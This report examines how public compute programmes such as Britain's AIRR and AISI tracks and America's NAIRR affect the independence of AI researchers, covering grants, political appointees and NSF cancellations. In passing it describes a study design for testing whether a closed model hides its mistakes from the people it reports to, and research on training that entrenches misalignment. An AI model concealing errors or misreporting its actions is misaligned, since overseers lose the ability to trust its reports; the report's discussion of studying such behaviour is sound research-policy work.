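The deception project needs money rather than GPU-hours, because the company keeps the closed model on its own servers. The team would place the model in a simulated office, give it a reason to hide a mistake, and compare its reports with its actions. Running 2,000 scenarios 50 times each would produce 100,000 conversations. At 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $20,000.

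NAIRR can give researchers credits from companies, including OpenAI credits for safety research. But these companies help match projects to resources, so a company may learn that a team plans to test its model before the test begins. The team could hide its request by asking only for government machines, but those can't run the company's closed model. The company could also object to the test under its terms of service, or close the team's account once the results start to look bad.

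In Britain the same team would struggle to meet one of AIRR's four criteria, which is to show that its progress depends on more GPU time. It could ask AIRR for GPU hours to run open-weight models that grade the conversations, but it would have to find the $20,000 elsewhere.

Suppose the third team suspects that a model used to flag doubtful visa applications is wrong far more often about some nationalities. The ministry won't share the model, so the team builds a rough copy from published documents and tests it on invented applications, using 3,000 GPU-hours. AIRR's Gateway route would suit this well because researchers can apply at any time, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, and the work doesn't have to fit a priority area. However, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires every project to aim for benefits within the country. Fewer wrongful refusals should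 count as such a benefit, though the ministry might disagree.

The team would have more trouble if it later wanted 50,000 hours for a full audit, because it would have to apply through the open access call. A visa system doesn't fit neatly into any of that call's science areas, and officials help make the final decision, though they now work for the business department, which doesn't handle visas. In the United States, reviewers might ask why the smaller project needs a national machine, since a university server with eight GPUs would finish it in about 16 days.

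The visa project is the most likely of the three to anger a government, and it needs the least public compute. A ministry could obstruct it more effectively by withholding documents than by refusing GPU-hours. The interpretability project depends much more on public compute but gives officials little reason to interfere.

### Does "AI for scientific discovery" include safety?

The *AI open access call* does not mention safety in any of its six priority areas. The best fit for safety research is AI for scientific discovery, which is open-ended and covers new software tools. Universities may also propose fundamental research, so an interpretability team that develops tools for examining models could apply under the call's wording as written.

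The call's scope is less helpful. It asks for projects that use GPUs to speed up "AI-driven scientific discovery across the UK's priority domains" and mentions economic value among the results it seeks. Interpretability research applies scientific methods to AI, so it may not fit a call that is mostly about using AI for science. Applicants review one another, so a fusion physicist might have to decide whether it fits. The ethics criterion wouldn't settle this, because it concerns how a team manages the ethical issues in its own project.

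Safety researchers can probably get compute from these programmes when they present their work as a new method. A project that only measures how often an existing system fails has a weaker case for compute, even if the measurement is more useful to the public. This gives researchers a reason to add a tool to a project that doesn't need one.

The government may have left safety off the list because AISI already has its own share of AIRR. That would be a sensible division of labour if outside researchers could use AISI's share on clear terms.

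### AISI's share of the machines

DSIT promised AISI a dedicated track, which AISI allocates itself, for evaluating foundation models, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and analysing risks from the most advanced AI. DSIT's reason was that AISI has to work independently and at scale, with reliable computing in a trusted environment. DSIT made no similar commitment to the independence of researchers who use the machines through AISI.

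Outsiders do get some of this time. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), from a group called Geodesic Research, thanks AISI for access to the Isambard cluster and says the work would not have been possible without it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also thanks AISI for its support but credits the Bristol supercomputing centre for the access, so those hours may have come from a different share.

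AISI does not appear to have published an application form, selection criteria or a list of recipients for this compute time. Researchers who already know AISI's staff can ask them, but a newcomer at a university with no safety group may not realise they can ask. AIRR's ordinary routes are slower and more bureaucratic, but their criteria are published and any eligible researcher can fill in the form.

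### AISI's grants

AISI also gives grants that pay for the people who use the compute. The funding-listings website Granted republished a statement from AISI that it had run three large grant programmes, none of which was accepting applications.

Two of them offered modest sums. The systemic safety grants were for protecting services and infrastructure that use AI, so they would have suited the visa project. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, they were worth up to £200,000 over 12 months, with computing where needed. Cummings (2026) counts 20 awards in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AISI's priority areas that would not happen without the grant.

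The Alignment Project, a global fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is much larger. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at more than £15 million, and a UK government press release announced up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. The first round eventually awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project*. That is an average of about £450,000 per project.

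Sharing £5 million of credits equally among 60 projects would give each about £83,000. At around $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy roughly 55,000 hours, close to the minimum award in AIRR's open access call. Unlike AIRR, the fund accepted teams from other countries, and it could provide credits for closed models. The deception project would therefore have had a better chance of getting credits from the fund than time on a supercomputer.

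The AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the first round's application process. Researchers first submitted a short expression of interest, including a problem statement of no more than 500 words. The Institute planned to shortlist applicants within a week. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to develop its proposal with help from an assigned expert, called a research sponsor. A panel that excluded these sponsors assessed the final proposals, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

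Those funders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Microsoft. A company could therefore score a proposal to test its own model for deception. The guidance gives no funder an explicit veto, but it doesn't explain how one funder's low score affects the decision. Requiring companies to recuse themselves from proposals about their own products would remove this conflict of interest with little downside.

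AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after the team reports on agreed milestones. A two-year grant of £450,000 comes to £18,750 a month, which the team's employer has to spend before AISI reimburses it. A university can manage that more easily than a small non-profit. AISI allows payment in advance only in exceptional cases. It also checks the final report against the agreed outcomes, so a team that finds something unexpected may have to persuade its sponsor before it can follow the new lead.

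The companies' involvement didn't prevent researchers from asking awkward questions in at least one project. The Alignment Project helped to fund *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which examines a way of improving a model's behaviour partway through training. OpenAI's alignment researchers had published on the same method a few months earlier. However, tests of a research method are less threatening to a company than tests of the product it sells.

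AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. In October the Treasury announced another £120 million to support AISI's testing, research and technical standards, so it's unclear how much will reach outside researchers.

### Tester, adviser and supplier

AISI tests companies' models, advises ministers about them, and gives outside researchers money and computing power. In late November, its two directors gave the government their view of the risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The directors also saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable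 systems.

Some people have more than one of these roles. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

There are good reasons for one body to test models, fund research and report to ministers. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, so it can spot a problem in testing, pay a university team to investigate it and tell ministers what the team found. Three separate bodies would probably take longer, and two of them might never see the original test.

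The arrangement can also narrow the evidence without anybody interfering in research. Suppose AISI thinks one method of controlling AI is promising and another is hopeless, and gives 90 per cent of its outside computing to the first. If a minister asks three years later which works better, AISI can honestly say the evidence for its preferred method is stronger, because nearly all the large experiments will have tested that method. A researcher who favoured the other method would have needed computing from elsewhere to prove AISI wrong.

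Some researchers may think AISI exaggerates the dangers of AI, and others that it is too gentle with companies. To run a large experiment, these critics would also need to ask AISI for help or compete for AIRR time under headings designed for other sciences. AISI depends on companies' goodwill for early access to models, and it recently expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind. It might therefore hesitate to support a team whose results could embarrass a partner.

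There seems to be no public case of AISI refusing or withdrawing compute because of a researcher's conclusions. That is only mildly reassuring, because AISI doesn't appear to publish which compute requests it grants or refuses. The November letter is better evidence that AISI will give blunt advice. But Burnham quoted it while calling for an international agreement on AI, so its conclusions helped a case he wanted to make.

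### From safety to security

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and AI that helps people make weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who study unfair treatment by AI systems then had less reason to look to AISI for support. Alignment researchers did much better, because the Alignment Project opened five months later, which the new name alone would not have led them to expect.

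The American change affected the vocabulary more directly. In March 2025 Wired reported that the US AI Safety Institute's parent agency had sent the institute's research partners a revised agreement. It dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of partners, and asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias. Nobody reported that the agency had ordered a partner to stop a particular study, so this looks like steering. But the agreement was private, and outsiders could discuss it only because somebody passed it to a journalist.

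The agreement did not apply to NAIRR, which is an NSF programme, but a university that worked with both agencies would have noticed which words the administration preferred.

The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November the institute had no permanent head, after one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

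Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politicians soften or bury the centre's findings. Others think a closer link to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, so it cannot offer grants on the scale of the Alignment Project. The administration also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

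AISI has also moved closer to the head of government, with its transfer to the Cabinet Office. For outside researchers, the more important difference from CAISI is that AISI still publishes. They can check its published tests, repeat some of them and dispute the conclusions, but they can do little with an unpublished CAISI report. American safety researchers also have no equivalent of AISI's computing track, and depend more on NAIRR and private support.

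### Computing from elsewhere

Researchers often combine several sources of support. For the Geodesic paper, AISI provided supercomputer time, OpenAI and Anthropic gave credits for their models, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supported the group. If Geodesic lost one source, it might be able to continue part of the work, but each source has its own drawbacks.

Philanthropic clusters come closest to a public machine designed for safety research. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has given outside researchers free GPU time. These researchers don't have to present their work as fusion or medical research, and no minister can change the priorities. But a few donors pay for much of the field, and they tend to agree about which dangers matter most. A researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated may find it harder to get time on a philanthropic cluster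 than on a government one.

Philanthropic money can also have links to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's funding, was an early investor in Anthropic, though this doesn't mean he influences research on Anthropic's models.

Company access schemes are sometimes the only way to study the newest closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered outside researchers free credits. The company chooses who takes part, can usually see what they do, and can end their access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by AI companies or by evaluators they choose. AISI is an exception, but it also often needs a company's cooperation.

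Researchers have the most freedom to choose their questions when they use university machines. A professor with a server in the department can test a ministry's visa model without telling an outside funder, and nobody can cancel the allocation. But department servers are small. Eight GPUs would take about 300 days to finish the interpretability project, assuming the model fitted on them and no one else needed the machine. A few institutions have larger clusters that solve this problem, though some of them also have company donors to please.

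### Can public computing free researchers from companies?

Supporters of public computing can reply that government influence is a smaller problem than dependence on companies. Training or altering a large model takes many chips, and companies own most of them. Public computing lets a researcher publish a warning about a popular training method without first getting a job at a company that uses it.

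The Isambard papers support this argument. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* is about a training method that can make bad behaviour harder to remove, and credits the public machine with making the compute-intensive research possible. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave so they can study it. On a public machine they can control the whole process and keep the resulting model, which is much harder with a closed model accessed over the internet.

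The argument has also become stronger as open-weight models have improved. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A team with enough chips can therefore study abilities that were recently available only through a company, without needing that company's approval.

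The difficulty is getting enough chips. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Each of Isambard-AI's chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would need at least 11 of them just to load. Most academics can't work on models this large without a shared machine.

Public compute helps much less with questions about a particular product. Finding that an open model deceives its users doesn't prove that a company's closed model does the same, and researchers can't test the closed model if the company refuses access, however much compute they have. Even Geodesic, which had time on one of Europe's larger AI supercomputers, used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to generate data and grade its results.

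## What protects researchers from political pressure?

Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, thinks researchers need protection from governments as well as companies. In Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*, she calls independence from government interests "another really big part of researcher independence". When she first saw NAIRR and similar state programmes, she wondered how the researchers who used them would stay independent. She doesn't object to government funding but wants it to come with safeguards.

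The coalition has more than 471 members in over 45 countries, including academics, journalists and civil society researchers. Its report, *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (2025), describes their situation using interviews, surveys and case studies from six continents. Tromble (2025), in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, writes that funding was the most significant challenge for 85 per cent of researchers, 60 per cent had trouble getting the data they needed, and nearly 70 per cent reported threats to their safety or security.

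The figures for technology researchers as a whole may be lower, because the coalition drew on its own members, and some people probably join such a group after clashing with a company or an official. *Public Interest Tech Research Vs. Corporate Studies* (Bridgwater, 2025) also quotes an analyst who warns that people often select themselves into online surveys. The coalition blames both the technology industry and political actors for the threats, but its headline figure combines the two, so readers can't tell from it how often governments are responsible.

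The coalition still recommends dedicated public funding for research on technology, according to TechBullion's *Global Study Flags Alarming Decline in Independent Tech Research*. If governments took that advice, more researchers would face the problem that worries Geurkink.

### The grants that NSF cancelled

In April 2025 NSF announced new priorities and began cancelling grants that didn't fit them, including grants for work on diversity and misinformation. It had ended more than 1,700 by late May, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). AERA, which represents education researchers, reports that 800 came from NSF's science education directorate and nearly 300 from its social science directorate. Nearly 200 belonged to Harvard University, whose grants NSF cancelled as a group.

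By November the number of cancelled grants had reached nearly 2,000, and researchers had got 420 of them back, about a fifth. The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn* (2025) takes both counts from Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks cancelled grants.

Researchers at the University of California have had the most success in court. Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm that represents them, reports in *Thakur v. Trump Litigation* that in 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore the researchers' grants. An appeals court agreed in part in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judges thought cancelling grants over diversity work probably breached the First Amendment, because the government was trying to suppress views it disagreed with. But they lifted the part of Lin's order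 protecting grants cancelled by form letter.

The Department of Justice then asked the Supreme Court, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, whether the First Amendment stops the government from "considering the viewpoints furthered by academic research". On 16 November 2026, the court declined to hear the case, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration's appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) reports that $150 million in grants was at stake.

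Under the appeals court's reasoning, these cancellations were interference as well as steering. NSF had approved the projects, then stopped them midway. However, the ruling is preliminary and covers one university system. The Supreme Court's decision not to hear the case neither endorsed the ruling nor made it binding on courts elsewhere.

In other cases, courts have ruled both for and against the administration. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let it cut off millions of dollars in medical research grants, at least temporarily, according to *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). In July 2026 a Massachusetts judge ruled that the administration couldn't use a change of policy to rewrite the terms of existing grants and then cancel them, according to *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award* (Law360). *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration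 Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants* (Gillies, 2026) reports that this ruling protects billions of dollars in grants.

Court cases are also slow compared with the length of a compute allocation. Lin's order came within months, but the appeal against it ended about a year and a half after NSF's first cancellations. A twelve-month allocation would have expired by then.

Cancellations can affect researchers who never lose a grant. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* describes a survey of American scientists about what they had done since January 2025 out of fear for their work or careers. Over half had checked or changed the keywords in their proposals, and almost half had reframed their topics. More than a third had abandoned plans for some of their research, and 43 per cent had warned students or colleagues to be careful about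 what they said in public. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, but even much lower rates would mean that a lot of research had changed without its funding being cancelled.

### Political appointees and grant decisions

In August 2025 President Trump gave political appointees a regular part in grant decisions through an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). Each agency must choose a senior appointee to set up reviews of new funding calls, and of individual awards before the agency makes them. Appointees also review existing awards every year.

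The order tells appointees to use their "independent judgment" and not to defer routinely to others' recommendations. Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies can still use peer review, but only as advice. At least one expert in the field must review each research proposal, and that expert may be the agency's own programme officer.

NSF officials have always made the final decisions, with reviewers only advising them. The order mainly changes this process by bringing in political appointees and discouraging them from simply following the experts. Agencies must also include grant terms that let them end an award "for convenience", including when it no longer serves their priorities. Those terms could weaken the Massachusetts ruling over time, because researchers who accept new grants will have agreed to them from the start.

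Some of the order's principles could help researchers. It asks agencies to fund some work with long-term potential alongside work that will produce quick results, and to support a broad range of recipients.

### Does any of this reach computing time?

The order covers grants, cooperative agreements and any "similar award of financial assistance", but doesn't mention computing time. A lawyer could argue that free GPU-hours are a similar award. However, allocating computing time transfers no money, and nobody appears to have applied the order to such an allocation.

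Trump's order covers NAIRR's new operations centre in San Diego, because NSF planned to fund it through a cooperative agreement. An appointee can therefore review the centre's award each year, and NSF is supposed to include terms that let the agency cancel the award for convenience. NSF published its call for bids less than four weeks after Trump signed the order, which already required an appointee to approve new funding calls.

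The order and the cancellations can also affect allocations indirectly, because NAIRR's computing time is harder to get and to use without a grant. An appointee who blocks a grant can therefore limit a team's computing without any contact with NAIRR.

The Energy Department, whose laboratories run some of the supercomputers in NAIRR, has cancelled grants for political reasons. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump*, the department admitted ending 283 grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and sparing 340 in states that voted for Trump. It chose solely by how the states had voted. There is no sign that it has treated computing time this way.

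Nobody appears to have documented a case in which NAIRR, AIRR or EuroHPC refused or withdrew an allocation because of a project's conclusions. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the programmes don't appear to publish the requests they refuse and nobody seems to have systematically studied unsuccessful applicants. An allocation that lapses without announcement also leaves no public trace, unlike NSF's cancellations, which Grant Witness was able to count.

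### The protections that exist

Researchers who use public computing have several protections, or would have them if Congress passed S.4441, but someone in government can override or ignore each one.

| Protection | What it covers | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The choice of projects | NSF for NAIRR; UKRI and the business department for AIRR; EuroHPC's governing board for "strategic" projects |
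| Haldane principle | Ministers' dealings with UKRI | Ministers, once they have considered it |
| NAIRR's open results rule | Publication | NSF, by changing the terms of its next call |
| NAIRR User Forum | Feedback on how the service runs | The operations centre and NSF |
| S.4441 advisory committee | Advice on how NSF manages NAIRR | NSF's director |

Peer review makes it harder for officials to choose favourites, because outside experts have to rate a project highly first. But it protects researchers only while they are applying. The grants NSF cancelled had already passed peer review. In Britain, officials have the final say on AIRR awards, and the organisers of the *AI open access call* reserved the right to change the assessment process "as needed".

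Under the Haldane principle, a British convention, ministers set broad priorities and researchers choose individual projects. It is named after Richard Haldane, who led an inquiry into the organisation of British government in 1918. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 put a weaker version into law. The Act defines it as the principle that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. This definition doesn't require researchers to make the decisions, so officials could read the reviews, choose a lower-ranked project and still argue that they had followed the principle.

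The Act requires ministers to "have regard to" the principle when they fund UKRI or direct how it spends the money. They must consider it properly, but can depart from it for a good reason. It is also unclear how far this duty covers AIRR awards, because the ministry helps to make them. The principle protects researchers least on the tracks controlled by AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit.

The NAIRR Pilot told applicants that "all project results must be open and publishable" and asked them to state where and when they planned to publish. A researcher can cite this rule if a supplier wants to keep a finding quiet. But the rule places a duty on researchers without committing the government to keep supporting a team that publishes an awkward result. It also can't help a project that loses its computing time before it has any results.

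The User Forum, with its elected chair and board, will give researchers a collective voice. Under NSF's terms, it will be independent of the operations centre, although the centre decides how it works at first. The forum's stated job is to share good practice and give feedback on efficiency and users' needs, and it has no formal say over focus areas or individual requests.

Companies have a more direct route to the government than users do. Suppliers organise their own forum, which NSF attends, and they can give feedback to both the operations centre and NSF's management office. The User Forum is expected to report only to the centre. NSF could easily correct this by attending the User Forum too and replying to it in writing. Even then, board members might hesitate to criticise NSF because they will need computing time.

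S.4441, the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), would require NSF's director to set up a more senior committee to assess the office that runs NAIRR and recommend changes. The bill would exempt this committee from the rules that normally require federal advisory committees to announce their meetings, open most of them to the public and make their papers available.

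Private meetings could help committee members speak frankly about a supplier or an official. But if they warned that NSF was turning down requests on a particular subject, the director could ignore them and researchers might never find out. The bill requires an annual public report on NAIRR's progress, but the director is responsible for that too. Congress could keep the meetings private and still require the committee to publish its recommendations, with the director's reply.

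### The case for political control

Governments have a strong argument for deciding how public research computers are used. Taxpayers bought them, and voters can remove a minister but not a peer reviewer. A party that wins an election after promising cheaper energy can reasonably give fusion researchers priority on a supercomputer.

Researchers also have their own interests, such as more students, more citations and larger machines for their fields, and proposal reviewers usually come from fields that already have many researchers. If a programme let its existing users make every choice, a subject that few of them studied might get very little, however much it mattered to the public. The August 2025 order's warning to agencies against funding "a select group of repeat players" is reasonable, because NAIRR and AIRR both favour applicants who have used advanced computers before.

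This argument works well for priorities that a government publishes in advance, but it is a weak reason to stop a study because of its findings. Voters can't judge a government's use of AI if nobody can publish evidence that it is failing.

Elected politicians may also disagree with one another. Congress funded the grants that NSF cancelled. NSF also plans to phase out an office that funds 64 per cent of American social science research, and researchers sued to stop it in November 2026, as Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* reports. They argue that the plan is illegal. If they are right, defending it as democratic would mean ignoring a law that elected politicians passed.

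### A share for researchers' own topics

A programme can let ministers set most of its priorities and still reserve some computing time for sound projects on any topic. If UKRI had reserved 20 per cent of the 8 million GPU-hours in the 2026 open access call, such projects would have had 1.6 million GPU-hours.

| | No reserved share | 20 per cent reserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours for priority areas | 8 million | 6.4 million |
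| Largest awards (1.4 million hours) they could cover | 5 | 4 |
| GPU-hours left over for smaller awards | 1 million | 800,000 |
| GPU-hours for researchers' own topics | 0 | 1.6 million |
| Smallest awards (50,000 hours) these could cover | 0 | 32 |

The government would give up about as much compute as one of the largest awards, and up to 32 teams could work on questions that ministers hadn't thought of. Each team would get the equivalent of nearly six chips running for a year. That would be enough for many studies of existing models, though not for training a leading one.

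UKRI could do this without a new system, because the open access call already divides proposals into pools with separate budgets. The reserved share could be one more pool, in which reviewers didn't score how well proposals match priority areas. UKRI would need to stop teams from entering the same project in two pools, or priority projects could take hours from both. It already has a similar rule for smaller firms, which can't use both the open access call and the Sovereign AI Unit's offer.

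Reviewers in an open pool would have a harder job, because they might have to compare a study of medieval handwriting with a test of chatbots. They would probably agree less often than specialists, which strengthens the case for a lottery among the proposals they consider good enough. The largest award might also have led to an important discovery that 32 smaller projects could not have made.

A reserved share limits steering better than it prevents interference. The researchers behind the visa project described earlier could apply without pretending that it contributes to one of the sciences on the government's list, but officials could still reject it at the final stage. Ministers could also shrink the share in the next call. In the United States, Congress could make that harder by fixing the size of the share in law, which the 2023 version of the CREATE AI Act did not do.

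### Reasons, records and longer awards

Written reasons would help to protect researchers at the final stage, when officials can depart from the reviewers' ranking. AIRR applicants see their reviewers' comments, but can't learn from them why officials departed from that ranking. UKRI could require officials to record the reason for each departure and send it to the applicant. An official could still invent a respectable reason, but would be committed to it in writing, and others could check it against later decisions. American researchers may need this protection more, because the appeals court lifted the order that had protected them from cancellation by form letter.

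Researchers would also need a way to appeal. A programme could ask someone outside the ministry to hear appeals, and limit them to procedural mistakes, cancelled allocations and decisions that went against the reviewers' advice. If every unsuccessful applicant could have the science reviewed again, the programme would have to run each round twice.

The programme would have to hold back some hours for successful appeals, because other projects would be using the rest by the time an appeal succeeded. Two per cent of an 8-million-hour call would be 160,000 hours, enough for three of the smallest awards. If nobody won an appeal, those hours could go to the next projects in line.

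Publishing refusals would let outsiders look for patterns. A full list could embarrass applicants and reveal their ideas to rivals, but a programme could publish the number of requests and awards by subject. Suppose it accepts 40 per cent of requests overall, but only 2 of the 20 that propose to test government AI systems. At the usual rate, it would have accepted about 8. If each request really had a 40 per cent chance, a result of 2 or fewer would happen about once in 280 times:

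0.6²⁰ + 20 × 0.4 × 0.6¹⁹ + 190 × 0.4² × 0.6¹⁸ ≈ 0.0036

The three terms are the chances of 0, 1 and 2 acceptances. So few acceptances wouldn't prove interference, because the 20 proposals might have been weaker or a poor fit with the priority areas. Someone who checked dozens of subjects would also expect an odd result or two by chance. But the result would justify a closer look, and nobody outside the programmes can currently make even this simple comparison.

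Longer awards would give officials fewer chances to drop a project quietly, but they would also leave less room for new teams. If all 32 projects in the reserved share received 50,000 hours a year for three years, no new team could get in until the fourth year. UKRI could stagger the awards and admit 10 or 11 teams a year, but a good team that missed one round would face more competition for fewer places.

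Even a long award needs terms that limit early termination to reasons such as misconduct, a security breach, failure to use the hours or a genuine emergency, because many of the grants that NSF cancelled still had time to run. A programme could also promise in writing never to end or refuse an allocation because of a project's findings. An honest agency would lose nothing by making this promise, and researchers would have a specific commitment to cite in an appeal or in court.

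Outside evaluation could show whether a programme keeps its promises. NSF may appoint a separate evaluator for NAIRR, in which case the operations centre will have to share information with it "as appropriate". But an evaluator chosen by NSF and dependent on it for the next contract would have a reason to soften its criticism. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be harder for NSF to influence. Britain's equivalent is the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament.

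The evaluator would need to see the rejected requests as well as the successful ones. It could take 50 of each, remove the names and original scores, and ask new reviewers to judge them. Some decisions would change by chance, because reviewers often disagree. If rejected projects that criticised the government or a supplier did much better the second time, while other rejected projects did not, the evaluator would have good reason to question the officials who made the original decisions.
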